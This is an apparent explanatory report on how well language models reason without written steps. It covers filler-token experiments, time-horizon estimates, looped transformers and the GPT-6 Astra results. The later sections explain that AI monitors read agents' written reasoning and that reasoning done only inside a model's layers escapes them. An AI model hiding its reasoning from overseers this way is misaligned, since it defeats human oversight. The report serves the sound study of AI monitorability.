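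There are other reasons not to treat 19 to 31 steps as a general ceiling. Guo and colleagues ran o3 and o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, and regard the figures for reasoning models as lower bounds. The two columns for unaided reasoning are also hard to reconcile, since Llama 3.3 70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o but lower accuracy on the longer puzzles. GPT-5 had already followed more than 2,000 additions in Sinha and colleagues' test, although a step involves a very different amount of work in the two tests. A running total is one short number, whereas here the model had to copy up to 16 items correctly at each step.

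The newest model in the table dates from November 2025. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested two later models, Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, at high reasoning effort on a different problem. A hidden formula combines many small terms, computed from a string of bits, into one output bit. The model is given the first g terms and 32 input-output examples, and must find the next term. This requires removing the known terms' contribution from each example, then finding which three of the 12 input bits explain what is left. A random guess would be right one time in 220.

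| Known terms | Sol 5.6, reasoning only | Opus 4.8, reasoning only | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

So strong models from 2026 still failed at long exact calculations in text, although Sol 5.6 was perfect with 15 terms. The test doesn't show where between 15 and 127 terms the failures begin, and it did not include GPT-6 Astra. A solver can evaluate the known terms in any order and combine them in pairs, so the chain of dependent steps is short, even though Koplow and colleagues describe the number of known terms as depth. The difficulty lies in the amount of work, because about half the known terms matter in each example, and 127 terms with all 32 examples require roughly 2,000 small evaluations. A solver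 could use fewer examples but would still need hundreds of evaluations.

### Reasoning that adds only tokens

Guo and colleagues told all 12 models to take as many steps as they needed and not to rush. This raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, which suggests that haste was not the main cause of the models' errors. Telling them how many swaps the shortest solution had raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points.

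A model may keep writing after it has found the answer to an easy problem. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while reasoning about a set of puzzles. On easy puzzles, the model often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, so cutting the reasoning short could have missed it. On the largest puzzles, it often settled on a wrong solution early and spent its remaining tokens on that.

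The same team also compared reasoning and ordinary models given equal numbers of tokens, which the ordinary models could divide among several shorter attempts. On MATH-500, a collection of competition problems, both kinds were about equally likely to produce a correct solution at least once. The reasoning models did better on the newer AIME exams, possibly because those problems are harder or because the models had seen fewer of them in training.

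Gekhman and colleagues found that repeating the filler phrase "Let me think." improved recall on one set of questions up to about 2,048 tokens. Performance then declined steadily as the text grew to 16,384 tokens.

At worst, the reasoning gets stuck in a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that had to move 18 disks in a Tower of Hanoi, moving each disk a number of times set by the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). The model began sensibly, then kept repeating one sentence about what the problem might mean, in which it wrongly stated that the required moves outnumber the usual minimum. Adding up the first 18 Fibonacci numbers would have shown that the puzzle has no solution, because they total 6,764 and 18 disks need at least 262,143 moves.

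### Multiplying directly, in writing or with a calculator

A model can also pass the calculation to another program. To multiply two numbers with a calculator, it only has to write both numbers and the operation correctly, then copy the result. The work inside the model hardly grows with the size of the calculation, although longer numbers have more digits that the model could miscopy.

Having a working program isn't enough if the model can't run it. Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen3 reasoning models solve one step of their problem with code, then took away the ability to run it. The models scored below 1% on the next step, even though they could still see the working program and revise their answers three times. Guo and colleagues gave models a solver that was always right, but the models still failed on 6 to 24% of the longer puzzles because they made mistakes in passing the problem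 to the solver or copying its solution.

The most recent scores for written work on large multiplication come from the June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math*, which tested each model five times on each of seven products, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789.

| Model | Correct answers out of 35 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 |
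| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 10 |

Long multiplication of two nine-digit numbers takes 81 one-digit multiplications, plus the additions. If the best models did this in writing, they went well beyond 31 steps without an uncorrected error. But it is unclear from the published results whether hidden reasoning or tools were on. The numbers also make a poor test, because their digits run in sequence and a model could have memorised the largest product, which is a well-known curiosity.

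The apparent progress since May 2025 is uncertain too. The first version of the test used a rounded number as the expected answer for the nine-digit product, so it would have marked a correct reply as wrong. The update fixed this but did not retest the older models.

The evidence on direct answers comes from other models and other numbers, such as GPT-4's failures at multiplying four-digit numbers in 2023 and GPT-2 Small's success with nine-digit numbers after training for that task alone. It therefore doesn't show how any one current model's accuracy compares with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with a calculator. Ranking these methods would require testing the same model all three ways on random numbers of each length.

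## Measuring frontier models without written steps, from December 2025

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published two studies of how well commercial models solve mathematics problems when they must answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested 21 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that adding meaningless text to the prompt made some of them more accurate. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published a few days later, converted the models' accuracy into the time a person would need to solve problems of the same difficulty.

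### Expressions and competition problems

One set of problems consists of 3,000 computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations, such as the earlier example, (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // again means division rounded down. A machine that works in parallel needs five rounds for its six operations:

| Round | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 | −35 × 23 = −805, and at the same time 77 − −56 = 133 |
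| 2 | −805 // 30 = −27 |
| 3 | −27 × −68 = 1,836 |
| 4 | −65 − 1,836 = −1,901 |
| 5 | 133 − −1,901 = 2,034 |

An error in an early round makes all the later rounds wrong. For example, the exact quotient in round 2 is about −26.83, and a model that drops the fraction to get −26 will answer 1,966.

An expression can have more operations without needing more rounds. The expression ((12 × −7) + (45 − 81)) × ((−63 // 8) − (20 × 3)) has seven operations, but four of them can start immediately, so the machine reaches 8,160 in three rounds. Greenblatt reports accuracy over the whole set, so his scores don't show how accuracy depends on serial depth. Opus 4.5 got 46.2% of the expressions right. If every operation were equally hard and mistakes were independent, its accuracy per operation would be about 88%.

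The other set has 907 competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school contests. Many need only basic algebra followed by arithmetic. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the set when answering immediately and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The true gap may be slightly larger, because Greenblatt thinks more than 2% of the answers in his key are probably wrong.

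### Turning accuracy into minutes

A score of 45% depends on how hard the problems happen to be. To get a more meaningful unit, Greenblatt borrowed the time horizon from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The method first assigns each problem a time t, the minutes a person would need. It then fits a curve to the model's right and wrong answers:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log<sub>2</sub> t)))

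Each model has its own fitted values of a and b. The chance of success is 50% where a = b log<sub>2</sub> t, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2<sup>a/b</sup>. The slope b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as problems get longer. If b were 0.69, for example, each doubling of the time would halve the odds of success. A model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes would then solve about 67% of the problems that take a person 1.75 minutes, 33% of those that take 7 minutes and 20% of those that take 14.

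GPT-4 solved 16.6% of the competition problems, Claude Opus 3 19.2% and Claude Opus 4 37.0%. Greenblatt left GPT-3.5 and two small Claude models out of an analysis of horizons because too few of the problems take a person under half a minute. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and across earlier models the horizon had doubled every nine months. At that rate, it would have taken about three more years to reach an hour, but Greenblatt later called GPT-6 Astra "a massive jump in opaque reasoning ability" in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*.

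The human times are the weakest part of the method, because no humans took the test. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with reasoning on, to estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME exam. He finds the estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer real measurements. If the estimates were all double the true times, the correct horizons would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with difficulty would also distort the trend. The method is somewhat circular too, since Opus 4.5 may have judged a problem quick because it recognised the solution, which would also help it answer without written steps.

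The estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fit is very sensitive to mistakes on very easy tasks, and reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Those figures come from METR's own tasks, which are mostly about software. A 35% reduction would lower Opus 4.5's horizon here from 3.5 minutes to about 2.3.

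### Filler and repeats

Earlier attempts to help models with filler text had mostly failed. The row of dots that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022 did not help LaMDA. A 2023 study by Lanham and others found no benefit from replacing written reasoning with dots in commercial models, as summarised in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only with special training. The models also had to learn from written solutions to the same task, with steps that could run in parallel. When the steps in those solutions depended on earlier results, filler gave no improvement on problems of length 12 or 14. One model scored above 95% at length 10, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the filler, so it had hardly been using the filler.

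The models Greenblatt tested had no such training, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. He either added "Filler:" and the numbers from 1 to N after each problem or repeated the whole problem several times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 600 of the arithmetic expressions.

| Model | Arithmetic, no addition | Count to 100 | Ten copies | Competition, no addition | Count to 300 | Five copies |
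|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 35.1 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 | 46–47 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

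The gains for Opus 4.5 are too large to be chance. Each condition used the same problems, so Greenblatt could compare results problem by problem. A gain as large as the model's six points on the competition set would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. On the full set of expressions, a second copy of the problem raised accuracy from 46.2% to 55.1%, ten copies raised it to 60.4%, and forty did no better than ten. Counting to 1,000 helped slightly less than counting to 100.

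Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting on the competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro was unusual, since counting lowered its score by 21 points on the same expressions where repeats raised it by 15. Filler can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with calculation, which may have happened here.

Repeats already helped Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model, which improved from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems. Greenblatt thinks repeats start to help once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and then lengthen its time horizon by about 30%. That threshold doesn't depend on accuracy alone, because GPT-5.1 started at 20.9%, higher than Opus 3, and gained nothing.

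Results on multiple-choice questions fit this pattern less well. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that extra tokens raised the scores of open models by up to 12.4 percentage points on general knowledge and science questions, and that smaller models tended to gain most. But choosing among given options is very different from evaluating an expression, and extra tokens may help with it for different reasons.

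### More positions, the same number of layers

Every filler token passes through all the model's layers, so it gives the model another place to calculate. In the example above, the model might compute 27 × 60 = 1,620 at one filler token and 27 × 8 = 216 at another, then add them. It might also start before it knows the quotient, by computing 26 × 68, 27 × 68 and 28 × 68 at different tokens and choosing the right product later. Nobody has observed a model doing exactly this, but it shows how parallel work could help with a chain of dependent steps.

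Filler can't extend the chain indefinitely, because it adds positions but no layers. Greenblatt likewise notes that filler can help with very serial problems without removing the limit that the layers impose.

Repeating the problem also lets the activations at every token in the second copy depend on the whole expression. In the first copy, the activations at −35 can't reflect the division by 30 that comes later. This may be why repeats helped GPT-5.2 with arithmetic when counting hardly helped.

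### Did the prompt only signal a hard question?

Greenblatt told the model in the prompt that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem before answering". One reader objected that this wording might simply have signaled that the question was hard and that a correct answer was expected. Models are often sensitive to such hints, so the wording alone could raise the score without any additional calculation.

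Greenblatt replied with four runs of Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. For comparison, its score with neither filler nor explanation was 45.2%.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler, with the original explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The filler helped almost as much when the prompt did not promise extra space, and the promise alone had almost no effect. This answers the objection about wording, at least for Opus 4.5, but does not explain what the filler does. Greenblatt had suggested that the model was deciding what to think about at each token, which he called basic "meta-cognition". Other readers thought that it might just be trying several approaches and keeping the best, and he conceded that he had used the word too loosely.

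### What two open models computed at the filler

Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models that had not gone through reinforcement learning for long reasoning. One of their tasks gave equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asked for 3da − 79. Solving this example takes four steps, which give 102, 81, 243 and 164. With filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is expected if the models use filler to work on the question.

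Greenblatt had found no clear gain for DeepSeek-V3 on his expressions, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the model. When DeepSeek-V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

As the model worked on these sums, the logit lens showed the first atomic number at early filler tokens and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum then appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

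For the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in the same layer order as when the model answered without filler. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before it wrote that value down. This supports the idea that filler spreads a single-pass calculation over more positions rather than turning it into a longer sequence of steps, although the comparison covers only one kind of problem.

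To test whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues also patched the filler. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and gave the model the stored attention data from the first question's filler while it answered the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This shows that the model used information in the filler about the particular problem. The model could still read the second question, which may explain why most swaps didn't fully replace its answer.

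### Thirteen models in mid-2026

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) replicated Greenblatt's result for Opus 4.5 in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They generated 1,000 expressions the way Greenblatt did and added a set of four-digit multiplications. They showed 13 models ten solved examples and used the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives some of the scores, without and with filler.

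| Model | Nested expressions | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

The multiplication scores were much higher than in 2023, when GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit products right by answering directly. A product of this size usually takes more than one token to write, so the models had a few forward passes to produce it. Scores can also depend on how a model is served. Qwen3.5 scored 99.3% through a commercial service but 90.6% when the researchers ran it locally.

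DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick improved at multiplication with filler but not at nested expressions. This is expected if filler adds only parallel work, because the digit products in a multiplication don't depend on one another, while the operations in a nested expression often do. Opus 4.5 improved on both, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

The scores for GPT-5.5 are harder to interpret because its interface didn't let the researchers begin the reply with "Answer:", which gave them less control over how it answered. The same problem affects Claude Opus 4.6, which had the largest gain from filler, from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested expressions. Judging by the published margins of error, its score with filler is based on about a fifth as many answers as its score without it. If the replies that followed the instructions were to easier problems, the real gain was smaller.

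Baherwani and colleagues also found effects that extra calculation can't explain. On the open model Qwen3-235B, they tried 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, digits of π and Fibonacci numbers. The kinds that harmed multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples gave the best results when it had ten. With Qwen3.5, lists of words reduced the multiplication score to nearly zero because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers.

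In another test of Qwen3-235B, the researchers blocked attention from the filler to everything before it. The model still multiplied better with filler than without, although the filler tokens could no longer contain any work on the question. Perhaps the filler changed how the model distributed its attention. A higher score with filler therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model calculated anything in the filler tokens. This result doesn't contradict Brauer and colleagues, who studied other models and tasks.

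### Minutes and serial steps

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses that a horizon measures how much serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A horizon of 3.5 minutes therefore doesn't mean that the model performs 3.5 minutes of human reasoning within its layers. The horizon doesn't measure how the model does the work, and the model usually takes far less time than a person.

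Two of Greenblatt's competition problems, each estimated to take three to four minutes, show the difference. One is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. A person might reason that the first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. A model that has often seen the problem of pairing eight things may simply recall 105. Opus 4.5 got this problem right.

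The other problem is to count the three-digit numbers that read the same in both directions and are multiples of 11. Opus 4.5 got it wrong. There are eight, from 121 to 979, and no famous formula gives the count. But a solver can check each possible first digit separately and then count the successes. The problem therefore has little serial depth, so the mistake is not evidence that the model ran out of layers.

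Horizons could therefore have risen because models know more results and recognise more types of problem, because they can do longer internal calculations, or both. The generated expressions are better evidence about calculation, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a random expression with six operations. GPT-4 got 10.5% of them right and Opus 4.5 got 46.8%. A model can still save steps on these expressions, since it may know that 35 × 23 is 805, which most people would have to work out.

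Opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined and Sheffield and colleagues made more specific, has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the model's design. Training does not change it, and two models of equal depth can have very different horizons.

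## Looped layers and the jump with GPT-6 Astra, September–December 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can solve much longer problems without written steps than its predecessors could. On a set of competition problems, it got 77% right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier that year. Shortly before the release, journalists reported that Astra was a looped transformer, one that runs some of its layers several times for each token. Looping lets a model do more steps in sequence before producing a token, which could explain the jump. OpenAI said, however, that Astra was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4, and in December researchers still disagreed about how much of the improvement came from looping.

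### How looping works

An ordinary transformer passes each token's activations through its layers once. A looped transformer then runs some or all of its layers again on the result, using the same weights. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. Each token's activations go through all 22 of the model's layers, then return to layer 1 and go through them again, so the model does 44 layers of calculation with 22 layers of weights. The second pass starts from the results of the first, so the same weights can carry out a further step.

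Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights, but it takes about as much computing as 44 separate layers would. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which repeated a single layer.

Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion weights, loops only the middle of its stack. For each token:

1. Two initial layers process the token's activations.
2. The model combines the output of these two layers with the result of the previous loop, and runs four shared layers on the combination.
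3. It repeats step 2 as many times as the user has chosen.
4. Two final layers turn the result into the next token.

With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the model stores only eight. Every loop receives the output of the initial layers, so the original input stays available throughout the calculation. Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so the model can work with 8, 32 or 64. It can also stop early, once two successive loops give almost the same prediction for the next token. According to Raschka, going beyond about eight loops hardly helped on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but GSM8K scores continued to improve.

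Ouro, which ByteDance released in 2025, loops its whole stack of layers. The version with 2.6 billion weights sends each token through 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. A trained exit gate selects which of the four passes supplies the output. The gate could let easy tokens stop early, but the public code runs all four passes before selecting one.

Looping might be especially useful for chaining facts. *Hopping Too Late* describes how a model can find the first fact only after passing the layers that could look up the second. A looped model reaches those layers again on its next pass. Looping also helped the small transformers that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained to combine facts. Raschka also describes *Beyond Parameters* (2025), in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step maths.

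More loops are not always better. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass added little and made training less stable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-compiled literature survey in which larger looped models tend to use fewer loops. Loopie, the largest in the survey at 20 billion weights, uses two.

### Chains that run from token to token

When a token goes through a layer, the model stores attention values for it so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for later tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop, so in loop 3 a new token attends to the values stored for earlier tokens in loop 3. Information then can't move from a later loop back to an earlier one, just as it can't move from a higher layer to a lower one in an ordinary transformer. A model with ten loops can therefore do at most ten loops of work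 in sequence before it writes a token.

Keeping a separate set of values for every loop takes a lot of memory, so Huginn's developers described a scheme in which loops share storage. If a model runs ten loops but has room for only five sets of values per token, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. In loop 1 for the next token, the model then reads the values it computed for the previous token in loop 6.

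The later token can therefore start from the earlier token's result, run its own loops 1 to 6 on it, and store the outcome for the next token. Over 100 tokens, such a chain could include about 600 loops, even though no token goes through more than ten. The model still has to write tokens to extend the chain, but they could be meaningless, because the stored values carry the intermediate results. These values give the model another route from later layers back to earlier ones, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues had observed that written text is the only such route in standard transformers.

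The chain grows only if the model handles tokens one after another, as it does when it writes. Programs usually process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so they would finish loop 1 for all of them before starting loop 6 for any. Sharing stored values between loops would then do little for a model that reads a question and answers with a single token. Nanbeige also performed worse when its two passes shared their stored values.

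Another design, the full-bandwidth transformer, mixes the last layer's activations from one token into the input for the next. Raschka dates it to August 2026. A model of this design with a billion weights wrote shorter reasoning without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was not shorter once it had been trained to follow instructions.

### What journalists reported and what OpenAI confirmed

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique called recurrent depth, which it likened to Huginn's, improved Astra's performance but also causes the model to reveal less of its thinking. According to the article, OpenAI was limiting the technique's use to keep the written reasoning readable. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had looped only part of the model.

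OpenAI has confirmed much less. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of the computation graph for its latest models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations. He called the reporting confused but neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. Raschka thinks it probably does, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement.

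Pachocki did not specify whether the figure covers one token or a whole reply, which would matter if Astra shares stored values between loops. OpenAI has also not published the number of loops, which *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses is three or four. Greenblatt pointed out that the statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable loop count that OpenAI had set low for now. Someone could later raise the count with little or no extra training, whereas an ordinary transformer has no such setting.

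The report caused alarm because companies supervise AI agents partly by reading what they write while they work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how a second AI model commonly reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning in order to stop it before it causes harm. That reviewer never sees reasoning that happens only in the layers. In the institute's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such supervision possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

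### Astra against GPT-5.5

Redwood Research had already tested unwritten reasoning in 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5, for *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In September, researchers gave Astra 37 of the same benchmarks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers without written steps.

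| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The arithmetic problems were too easy to separate the two models, so the 897 competition problems are the best evidence about longer calculations. They are apparently from the set on which Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 45%.

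Filler tokens raised Astra's score further. Counting to 10 after the problem added 2 points, counting to 100 added 9.5, and counting to 500 added 12.4, which brought the score to about 89.5%. Counting to 1,000 did no better. Opus 4.5 had needed written reasoning to reach a similar score. On one set of numerical questions about strategy, however, counting to 10 lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

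Sudoku and KenKen hardly fit this picture of rapid progress. In KenKen, the solver fills a grid so that no digit repeats in a row or column, and the digits in each outlined group combine to a given number. Both puzzles often require trying a digit, following its consequences and going back if two of them conflict. In a chain of lookups, each result determines the next step, so there is nothing to undo. Ten such steps may therefore be much easier to do internally than a short search with several branches.

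The test conditions differed between the two models. Astra received a different instruction, to answer from immediate recall, and gave one answer per question, whereas GPT-5.5 gave eight. Astra's reasoning was set to low because that setting produced no reasoning tokens, while GPT-5.5's was off. These differences could account for a few percentage points of the rise from 39% to 77%, but hardly for all of it.

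### A time horizon of 8 minutes to 1 hour

Redwood Research estimated that GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes and that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The researchers had expected this trend to take horizons past seven minutes by 2028 and to about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes.

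The range is wide because Astra failed too few problems for its 50% horizon to be estimated precisely. A good estimate requires problems short enough for the model to solve and others long enough for it to fail. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and few problems in the suite take a person hours. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, each doubling of the time a person needs cut Astra's odds of success by only about 17%. The fitted curve therefore falls slowly and reaches 50% only at 150 minutes. Resampling the data to estimate the uncertainty gave an upper limit far beyond any task in the suite.

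They then invented ten benchmarks of 500 problems each, with human completion times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every problem. With these assumed failures included, each doubling of the human time cut the odds of success by about 32%, and the estimate fell from 150 minutes to 19. The interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour also comes from this version of the data.

The assumption has a large effect on the estimate:

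| Invented benchmarks, all scored 0% | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes |
| Ten, starting at 2 hours | 21 minutes |
| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes |

(These are medians over many resamplings, so they differ from the figures for the fitted curve itself.)

One reader asked what justified adding failures that nobody had observed. The researchers answered that Astra already fails many sudoku and KenKen puzzles that take people minutes, so it would presumably fail longer ones too. That guess is reasonable for puzzles but weaker for chains of lookups, where Astra had not yet made a mistake at ten steps.

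Other calculations avoid the invented data. When the researchers dropped the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, they got a horizon of 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out the model's best results. The competition problems alone are more informative, since Astra solved many but not all of them. They give a median estimate of 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41). UK AISI had separately estimated 30 minutes, also only for maths. A horizon of about half an hour is therefore fairly well supported in mathematics but much less so elsewhere. Across the 16 benchmarks with usable results, individual horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an agent's actions.

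A model is also expected to fail half the tasks at its 50% horizon. At an 80% success rate, the fitted horizon for short answers was 60 seconds without the invented benchmarks and 90 seconds with them, so the 80% horizon hardly depends on the assumption.

### Longer chains of facts

Subramani objected to the 30-minute figure because Astra got several of his questions wrong that would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes. He wrote 24 questions, most of them chains of facts, and asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each one at least 20 times. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

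Subramani's longest chain leads from Einstein's birthplace to a chemical element. Its last step uses the number of letters in an inventor's surname as the element's atomic number. He shortened the chain from the front by supplying the earlier answers.

| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
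| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Replacing "the birth city of Albert Einstein" with "Ulm" removed one easy lookup but tripled Astra's accuracy. Einstein's birthplace is such a common fact that the model had surely learned it, so the failures probably came from the length of the chain. The lowest score needs some caution because most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that guessed among the roughly seven likely elements would sometimes be right.

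Subramani places Astra's limit at four or five hops when one or more of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. In early 2026, no model Greenblatt tested had done clearly better than chance on four hops. But neither Astra nor Sol ever decoded a message when it had to work out the cipher from one example. That task requires finding a rule as well as applying it, so it is more like the grid puzzles than the fact chains.

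### Chains of arithmetic in LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench tests calculation almost alone, whereas fact chains also test knowledge. Its programs are randomly generated and can be any length. One example starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, followed by 20 lines such as b = b − d, d = a + 1 and c = c // b. After each line, the prompt includes a short note inviting the model to work out the new value as it reads. The model must then give the final value of d as a single number.

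The number of lines overstates the serial depth. In this example, nine of the 20 lines have no effect on the answer, because nothing they compute feeds into the final value of d. The other 11 include a chain of eight:

| Line | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = 9 − 3 | 6 |
| 3 | b = 6 − 2 | 4 |
| 4 | c = 9 − 4 | 5 |
| 7 | c = 5 // 4 | 1 |
| 8 | c = 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 9 | c = 4 + 3 | 7 |
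| 18 | a = 7 − 3 | 4 |
| 20 | d = 4 + 5 | 9 |

The 9 in line 4 and the 5 in line 20 come from the other three lines, which can be computed in parallel with this chain. But a model that reads from the start has no information about which lines will matter, so it may have to keep track of all four variables.

In the first results, the number of steps at which Astra still succeeded half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The reported reasoning token count was zero for every model except GPT-5, which had no setting to switch reasoning off.

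Part of Astra's lead came from sometimes predicting the result of long single-variable programs without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because some results become much more common than others. For example, dividing a small number by a larger one and rounding down always gives 0, whatever the earlier steps produced. Two new versions of the test removed these operations. One used only swaps, and the other used addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit comparison known as exclusive or. Each of these can produce any value, so the final number is harder to guess.

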